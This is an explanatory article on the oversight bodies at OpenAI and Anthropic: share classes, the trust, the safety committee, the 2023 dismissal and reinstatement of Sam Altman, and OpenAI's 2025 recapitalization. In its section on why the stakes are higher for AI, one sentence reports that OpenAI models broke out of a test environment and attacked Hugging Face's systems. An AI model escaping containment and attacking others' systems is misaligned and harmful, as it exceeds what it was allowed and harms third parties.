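# Governance restructurings that weaken oversight bodies at AI developers

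## What are the oversight bodies at AI developers, and what powers do they hold?

An oversight body is a board, trust, nonprofit parent or committee with formal power to restrain a company's executives. Every company with a board of directors has one, and two of the leading AI developers have added others. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can stop the release of a model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. Both arrangements rest on similar reasoning, that people who build a potentially dangerous technology for profit will sometimes have to choose between safety and money, and that someone other than an investor should have a say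 in that choice. How much these bodies can restrain executives depends on which powers they hold and who can take those powers away.

### From shareholders to executives

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose and supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the staff. Shareholders cannot order the company to cancel a product, but they can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive. In explaining why it created the trust, Anthropic points out that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock. These arrangements encourage directors to focus on shareholders' returns.

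Companies can alter the chain by issuing classes of shares with different voting rights. A company's charter (in Delaware, its certificate of incorporation) sets each class's voting and financial rights, which need not be proportional. Founders commonly use this to sell most of a company while keeping most of the votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

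Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. The public buys Class A, which has one vote per share. Class N, held mostly by business partners, has no votes except where the law requires them. The other three classes carry votes but no economic rights. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees hold Class E and vote on a few limited matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' 50.1% to the trust's majority of seats, because the two figures apply to different votes.

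When an AI developer has a nonprofit parent, the nonprofit's board sits at the top of the chain of control. A nonprofit has no shareholders; its directors owe their duties to its mission, and a state official enforces those duties. In Delaware, OpenAI's legal home, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock, also called Class N, which elects the board, unlike Anthropic's Class N shares, which normally carry no vote for directors.

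Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of beneficiaries who could take neglectful trustees to court, so someone else has to enforce it. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the design as the company's outside lawyers, the enforcers are the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The public, on whose behalf the trustees are supposed to act, cannot enforce the trust. The trust does gain some independence over time, because the company chose the first trustees but trustees now choose their successors, after consulting the directors and the chief executive.

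A board committee is a smaller group of directors to whom the board delegates a subject. The board can ordinarily take that authority back, so it matters which board a committee belongs to. OpenAI's SSC belongs to the Foundation's board, so OpenAI Group's directors cannot withdraw its authority. Anthropic's safety and risk committee belongs to Anthropic's board. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists both among the directors whom the trust elected, which gives the trust indirect influence over the committee's work.

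### Six powers

An oversight body can hold any combination of these:

1. Appointing and removing directors, or appointment power. It reaches every decision the board makes, though slowly, through the people who make them.
2. Removing the chief executive. This right ordinarily belongs to the company's own board, so a parent or a trust has it only at one remove.
3. Halting a release, or halt authority. It settles a single decision at once and requires nobody's dismissal.
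4. Receiving information. A body that hears about worrying test results after the launch has nothing left to halt.
5. Hiring its own staff and advisers. Part-time directors without analysts have to take the executives' word for how large a risk is.
6. Blocking changes to its own powers. Without this, others can amend, bypass or dissolve the body against its will. Any procedure for doing so is an override.

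Each of these powers comes with conditions. The SSC's halt authority is unusually broad. Under OpenAI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General, the committee can stop a model even if the company's risk thresholds would permit its release. But Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the chief executive or a delegate ordinarily makes the release decision, so the committee has to step in to stop a model. At Anthropic, it is less clear who has the final say. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that executives defer to the board on such questions.

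The oversight bodies also have different rights to information. The SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and receives the same information as its directors. Anthropic's trustees have to request information. According to Morley and colleagues, they can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

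An oversight body's right to block changes to the rules that grant its powers protects all its other rights. Suppose an AI developer's safety council has every other power listed here. It picks the directors, can dismiss the chief executive, can halt any release, sees all test results and employs ten analysts. These rights are in the company's bylaws, which a simple majority of shareholder votes can change, and the chief executive holds 55% of the votes. If the council halts a model one afternoon, the chief executive can sign a shareholder consent that evening to turn the council into an advisory panel, then release the model the next morning. The panel could no longer stop the release, see the test results, pay the analysts or dismiss anyone. Dismissing the chief executive before the vote would not have helped, because he or she would still hold the shares.

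OpenAI Group needs the OpenAI Foundation's approval to issue most new kinds of voting stock, or to change the charter in ways that single out the Foundation's special shares for harm. These rules protect the Foundation from outsiders but not from its own directors, who may give up the special shares if they choose. Anthropic's trust is less protected. Its designers let a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe for an untested structure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

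### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Directors therefore need not put the public benefit first. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it over the long term. OpenAI Group's is the Foundation's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) benefits all of humanity.

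The statute gives no formula for the balance and leaves directors wide discretion. They owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. A director who makes an informed decision, without a conflict of interest, has met the duty to balance unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. The board must report on its progress to stockholders at least every two years, but need not publish the report unless the charter or bylaws require it, and only stockholders above a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balance. After a careful discussion, a board could therefore launch a risky model, or hold it back and lose shareholders money, with little legal risk under this statute. This freedom is the main thing the PBC form provides. Anthropic reached much the same view when it created the trust, that the form permits directors to weigh the public's interests without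 making them accountable to the public.

OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security.

Ending PBC status is easier than it used to be. The older Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required an ordinary company to get approval from two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to become a PBC. The current subchapter sets no special vote for adopting or dropping the status and leaves both to general corporate law. Under section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, the board proposes a charter amendment and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it. A class of shares whose special rights would suffer votes separately, and a charter can set stricter requirements.

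A company's own charter is therefore the main protection for its public purpose. OpenAI Group cannot amend the article that states its mission without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before giving it. At Anthropic, the co-founders' Class F share supplies a majority of the general vote by itself. Under a bare majority rule, the co-founders would therefore control the shareholders' half of a decision to amend the charter, except where the charter gives another class a say.

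### Entrenchment, insulation and routine change

Entrenchment is a change that makes it harder for overseers to remove or overrule a company's leaders. Insulation from investors protects a company's decisions from shareholder pressure. People often confuse the two because the same legal devices produce both. The difference depends on who gains the power that shareholders lose. A company has insulation without entrenchment if that power goes to independent trustees who can dismiss the directors, but it has both if the power goes to the chief executive.

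Anthropic's Class T shares move the election of most directors from investors to trustees with no financial stake. Its Class F shares move most of the remaining shareholder power to seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. Class F clearly entrenches the co-founders against ordinary shareholders. Whether it also entrenches them against the trust depends on how the override works.

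The people who exercise a power can matter as much as its wording. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, but most of the Foundation's directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sit on the Group's board. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain, warns that if these overlapping directors put the business first, the Foundation's appointment power would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft, serving as an ordinary takeover defense instead of protecting the mission.

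A change is routine if it leaves the six powers roughly where they were, even if it looks dramatic. In September 2026, Anthropic cut the trust's holding from 1,000 Class T shares to one, but this was a bookkeeping step before the public offering, and the trust kept its right to elect directors. Appointing new directors is usually routine too. The OpenAI Foundation announced in 2026 that David Vélez, the head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of the financial company BNY, would join both OpenAI boards. Companies often recruit such executives, but Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that both men run significant OpenAI customers. A routine appointment can therefore weaken oversight a little if it adds directors with reasons to go along with the company.

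### Why the stakes are higher for AI

At most companies, any harm from a leader who can't be removed falls first on shareholders, who knew the terms when they bought their shares. They may not be harmed at all. Lichtenberg reports that, in Ritter's data, technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after going public.

Returns of that kind leave out harm to everyone else. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and Anthropic bases its case for the trust on these externalities. Unlike customers, workers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain with a company over the risks it bears, and an ordinary board has less reason to protect the public as the potential harms grow. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the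 systems of another company, Hugging Face. If more capable models can do more harm, a leader's bad decision may be impossible to reverse, which makes the ability to overrule that leader beforehand more important.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that a safety-minded founder needs protection from impatient investors or a hostile buyer. The argument has force, and it is a large part of why Anthropic is structured as it is, but it supports insulating the company from investors much better than it supports entrenching the founder. A founder's judgment can fail or change, and an oversight body that the founder can overrule would be of no use when that happens. Independent overseers can fail too, and Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

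### The main bodies and their powers today

The table gives formal powers as of late 2026. Its first column needs a caveat because some directors sit on both of OpenAI's boards, though Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September, sit only on the Foundation's. Anthropic's trust gets its rights to information and resources from its founding agreement. Its powers may also extend somewhat beyond electing directors, since Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that it can stop company decisions. Popular AI, citing the prospectus, reports that the trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management.

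| Power | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove directors | Appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors; can remove any | No | Elects and removes a majority (four of seven seats) |
| Remove the chief executive | Only through the Group's directors | No | Only through the directors it elects |
| Halt a release | Through the SSC | Yes | No explicit power |
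| Receive information | Access to the Group's research, models and employees | Chair observes Group board meetings and receives its papers | On request, with exceptions; advance notice of some major actions |
| Own staff and advisers | Can require reasonable support from the Group | No public sign of dedicated staff as of September 2026 | Can request company resources |
| Block changes to its powers | Yes, through its Class N stock | No; its authority comes from the Foundation's board | In part; founders and employees together can overrule it |

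## What happened after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023?

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later it agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him throughout, which makes the episode the best evidence so far on whether an oversight body at an AI developer can remove a leader who wants to stay.

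### Five days in November

The board had six members that week. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, ran the company. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, was its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors with no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the independent directors removed Altman as chief executive and director, and took Brockman off the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but it gave no example.

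Almost nobody had any warning. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit and reconstructed the timing. The night before the removal, the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and their choice for interim chief executive. She called Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. By that night, Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, had resigned.

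By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary to employ OpenAI's staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later confirmed that the company had estimated the cost of hiring them at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had yet to receive. On Sunday, OpenAI's directors refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to follow them.

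The staff letter began to circulate on Monday. By that evening 747 of 770 employees had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors who still opposed Altman's return reinstated him and resigned. The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", according to the text quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Sutskever, who had supported Altman's dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

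According to the letter, the board had told executives that letting OpenAI perish would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever later testified that Toner had said something like this and that he had disagreed. Her argument is coherent, since OpenAI's mission concerns humanity rather than the company, but it was a very poor message for people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

### The terms of Altman's return

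By Tuesday the two sides were bargaining over who would sit on the next board, and Altman was consulting Microsoft by text message. GeekWire reported the messages in 2026, after a court exhibit revealed most of the names in them. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. Nadella testified that he objected to her and to the investor Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He added that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion.

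Altman then proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was too mercurial to be deciding Altman's future. Altman was not happy about it either, but wrote that he would accept it because "i want to save this".

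Altman and Taylor told employees that the three men would form an initial board, recruit further members and oversee an independent review of the events. Microsoft would get a non-voting observer. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and neither Altman nor Brockman returned to it. The old directors won some concessions, because one of them stayed and Altman accepted an investigation and the loss of his seat. He regained the seat in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

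### The outside review

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review, and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs but, as OODAloop (2024) noted, not the report itself.

The law firm WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It criticized the directors for acting in a hurry, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. It concluded that the directors had acted within their rights, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

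The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal does not show that the board was wrong to remove him. Very little that a chief executive does will oblige a board to dismiss him, and a board may do so simply because it no longer believes what he tells it. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's statement of November 17 accurately described its reasons, which on balance favors the former directors. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman had misled them. The interviews, the particular complaints and the lawyers' view of each complaint all stayed private, so outsiders cannot check how the committee got from these findings to its "full confidence" in Altman.

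### Two accounts of a breakdown in trust

Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman," which leaves open who was at fault. Toner thinks the distrust was justified. In a 2024 podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024), she said that Altman had spent years withholding information from the board, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and in some cases "outright lying". She and her colleagues had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. When she and McCauley published similar criticisms, Taylor and Summers replied that they did not accept them.

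The two sides largely agree about the facts of the ChatGPT release, at least. McCauley testified that it was "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman acknowledged in the same litigation that he probably had not emailed the directors about ChatGPT. But he considered it a research preview of existing technology, and said they had been discussing a chat product for months.

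Much of what the public knows comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a judge dismissed in May 2026 after an advisory jury sided with the company (KTVU, *Live updates*). The record is lopsided because Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his case. Sutskever's October 2025 testimony, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, is probably the most useful part because it contains evidence for and against both sides.

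At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he thought "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and a majority of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

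The board's membership was already in dispute before the dismissal. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he and Altman had discussed asking her to leave the board, and that he had supported the idea at least at one point. After the dismissal, the directors held brief talks with Anthropic about a merger in which its leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the plan and recalled that Toner favored it most. The merger did not happen because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

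Sutskever's evidence against Altman was weaker than the length of his 52-page memo suggests. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati, and he had not checked her accounts with the others involved. One claim concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through an internal safety review, and Sutskever conceded that he knew about this only secondhand. He called the removal "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

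Murati has since stood by the substance of her criticism of Altman. In recorded testimony, she said that he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the directors acted on a pattern of behavior, including "his resistance of board oversight," rather than on any one cause. Altman denied the accusations. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said in court, according to California Insider, and he attributed the dispute to misunderstandings.

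WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the reason for the removal can be correct but still misleading, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't supervise safety, whether or not a particular product worries them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the business, at a time when the stakes for safety were about to rise.

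### Why the decision did not last

No outsider had the legal power to reverse the dismissal. Microsoft's investment agreement gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, mergers and dissolution, but Microsoft had no board seat and no vote on who ran the company. The directors reversed the dismissal themselves because the people and companies they depended on would not accept it.

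The board first faced pressure from staff, who threatened in a letter to resign. One researcher who signed it, Noam Brown, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern." A mass resignation is ordinarily hard to carry out, because hundreds of people have to find new jobs and give up shares they have not yet received. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff removed most of these obstacles within a weekend. It is unknown whether the signatories would have left. The directors were at first prepared to test the threat, according to The Irish Times, but they settled before anyone had to choose. Altman later boasted that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

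Employees also had a financial stake in the outcome. Just before the dismissal, OpenAI was close to completing a deal that would let them sell shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal left the sale in doubt. After Altman returned, the sale was set to go ahead, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*). It closed by February 2024 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation*, 2024). Thrive Capital, the venture firm leading the purchase, was also among the investors working to bring Altman back.

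Nobody has shown how many employees signed for the money, and many clearly thought the board had behaved badly. Sutskever, who valued his stake at about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares and had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. But almost all the employees had a financial incentive to sign. OpenAI had kept its independent directors free of financial interests so that they could put the mission first, but the directors needed employees to carry out their decisions, and those employees stood to lose a great deal if the company collapsed.

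OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and cloud servers. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had itself taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI". Microsoft therefore had a strong reason to keep the team together and away from competitors. It could also offer Altman's group the computing power that a new startup would have struggled to find.

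The board made matters worse by failing to explain its decision. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors and suspected "jealousies", according to Courthouse News. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing. They had the memo throughout, but one likely reason for their silence is that its evidence came mainly from Murati, who by then was campaigning for Altman's return, and that they had not verified it.

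Secrecy had made the removal possible, but it also left the directors without allies when the reaction came. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The lack of allies was the easiest of the board's weaknesses to fix. A documented case, shared early with Microsoft and senior staff, might have divided the opposition, but it might equally have reached Altman before the board acted, which Sutskever feared.

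### Repair or replacement?

People who think the old board failed see the new one as a correction. Nadella called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said OpenAI needed directors mature enough to keep the company from blowing up. The March 2024 changes fit this view. The board recruited Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and added committees.

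The less flattering reading is that Altman exchanged overseers who had turned against him for ones he found acceptable. Fortune (2023) wrote that he had "secured a more favorable board." The text messages partly support this. Altman and his largest investor both had a say in choosing the people who would investigate him. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who left. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his candidates had a safety background, Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem.

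Neither Altman nor Microsoft got everything they wanted. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates and OpenAI initially chose none of them, but Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had proposed, joined four months later. Altman accepted Summers reluctantly. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. Altman appears to have been able to block directors more easily than he could choose them, which still gave him considerable influence over who would review his conduct.

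The board has changed a good deal since then. In the table, the row for May 2026 covers arrivals and departures since March 2024.

| When | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Taylor (chair), Summers | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley |
| March 2024 | Altman (returning), Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo | |
| By May 2026 | Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi | Summers, Simo |
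| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | |

Most of these changes are weak evidence of how much control Altman has over the board. Summers resigned in November 2025 after lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). Nakasone is a retired general, and Ogunlesi chairs an infrastructure investment firm. Vélez and Vince, both financial executives, joined as OpenAI was considering a stock market listing in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

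Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Christiano matter more, because they bring back some of the expertise that Campbell missed. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, then founded a nonprofit in the same field. The OpenAI Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. His appointment is the best single piece of evidence for the repair reading, though it came almost three years after the crisis.

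On balance, the first board looks more like a replacement, and the later appointments have repaired part of the damage. It is harder to judge how independent the current directors are in private. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it's "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it doesn't have to publish much. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo remains, and Altman again has a vote on the board that oversees him.

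A future board that wanted to dismiss the chief executive would have more experienced directors and better procedures than the 2023 board had. It might also face more determined resistance, because employees with shares could have far more to lose. Investors valued OpenAI at about $86 billion in the 2023 share sale and at $852 billion by May 2026.

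## What did OpenAI's for-profit conversion take from the nonprofit, and what did it leave?

The directors who took over OpenAI after the 2023 crisis led a nonprofit that still managed the entire business. Within a year the company was planning to end that arrangement. Two state attorneys general objected, and the recapitalization of October 28, 2025 was the compromise. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept a veto on safety matters and the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It no longer directly manages the rest of the business, and it lost its claim on the largest profits.

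### The charity and its capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit without shares, incorporated in Delaware by a certificate filed on December 8, 2015, which it also submitted to California's charity regulator (OpenAI, 2017). California shared authority over the charity because the work happened there. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* cites state precedents that let California's attorney general protect the assets of out-of-state charities. It argues that OpenAI had built up its assets in California and had hardly any contact with Delaware.

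In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for larger-scale research. Investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of investors' returns. The nonprofit's board also managed the subsidiary directly, so the same board governed both, and its overriding duty was to the mission.

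The nonprofit also had a special claim on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the technology OpenAI was trying to build. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover it. If the company built AGI, the nonprofit could decide not to sell it.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

News broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit's board and receive billions of dollars in shares, though according to Transformer he reportedly took none in the end. That December, OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to "run and control OpenAI's operations and business," while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other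 minority shareholder. Press reports in January 2025 put its proposed stake at about $30 billion.

OpenAI's leaders pressed for this change, arguing that the company needed far more capital than before and that its success would leave the nonprofit better funded. The need was real. Fortune reported that OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft had restricted its ability to raise capital, and that the October 2025 deal lifted that restriction.

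The main legal objection was that no sum of money could replace the nonprofit's control of the company. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it, so control over how the company develops AGI is central to the charity's work, and giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public. A charity can often sell a building for a fair price and spend the proceeds on its cause, but a foundation with $30 billion for clinics and schools could not stop its former subsidiary from releasing a dangerous model. The company's directors would have had to weigh safety against shareholders' returns.

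In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit's control had already failed and that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. The group asked the attorneys general to reject a later version of the plan, which would have given the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

### Who forced the reversal

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Jennings had opened her review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that lawyers for both states argued the public mission had to survive the restructuring.

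OpenAI gave a similar account but credited its directors more. In a letter to Bonta's office ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's board had decided after "serious deliberation," talks with civic leaders and engagement with both attorneys general. Advocates helped make the legal case, but pressure from the attorneys general probably mattered most because they could take OpenAI to court over its charitable assets.

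Keeping the nonprofit in control may also have suited OpenAI's managers. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights as a defense against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. *Not For Private Gain* cites this report to support its warning about takeover defenses.

In a second letter in May, the coalition Not For Private Gain again objected, arguing that the PBC form does not put the mission first and that only the company's certificate of incorporation could. The attorneys general obtained part of what the coalition wanted. OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13 and signed its agreement with California on October 27. Delaware approved OpenAI Group's 30-page certificate at 8:07 the next morning, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*.

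### The three structures compared

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | The nonprofit's board managed the business itself | The nonprofit would have had a minority shareholder's vote | The Foundation alone appoints; it or a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove |
| Mission | Ahead of profit in all decisions | Balanced against profit, at best | The only consideration on safety and security; balanced against profit elsewhere |
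| Safety decisions | The nonprofit's board and its safety committee | No role for the nonprofit | The Foundation's safety committee has an approval right |
| Profits | About 2% of the equity, plus everything above the caps | About $30 billion of equity, by press reports | 26% of the equity, plus a warrant |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right beyond safety decisions and the choice of directors |
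| Changes to the rules | The nonprofit's board, subject to Microsoft's veto over restructuring | A minority shareholder's vote | The Foundation must approve six kinds of change |

Most of the table's first two columns come from a comparison by Not For Private Gain, which called the result "a substantial improvement" on the 2024 plan and a significant downgrade from the structure before it. Both judgments seem right, because OpenAI first proposed to abolish the oversight body and then agreed to keep a weaker version of it.

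The loss is clearest in decisions unrelated to a particular model's safety. When OpenAI Group's directors decide how to lobby on an AI bill, for example, they may now weigh the mission against shareholders' returns, whereas before the conversion the mission came first. How much the nonprofit lost depends largely on how broadly the company defines "safety and security", and it has not published a definition.

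The Foundation's veto over rule changes is fairly strong. It covers the new voting shares and charter changes already described, and OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to amend the corporate governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, or issue more of the special Class N shares. One exception in the agreement with the California Attorney General lets the company issue Class B common stock for acquisitions without that approval. The new shares would not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but they would reduce its percentage of the company, which matters when shareholders vote to remove a director.

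### Who can remove a director

The Foundation's board can remove any OpenAI Group director on its own at any time. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain takes these terms from the certificate of incorporation. The agreement with California is consistent with them, because it calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but not its power to remove them. Transformer missed this difference and reported both powers as exclusive.

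The coalition worries that shareholders could vote to remove directors who take the mission too seriously, though at present that would be hard. When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If every share carries an equal vote, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of their combined shares to reach two-thirds without the Foundation, which they could not do without Microsoft. If they did remove directors, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

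The Foundation's protection weakens as its percentage of the shares falls. If it held 15%, holders of less than four-fifths of the other shares could remove a director against its wishes. OpenAI has good reason to keep issuing stock, so the Foundation's percentage could fall that far without anyone intending to weaken it.

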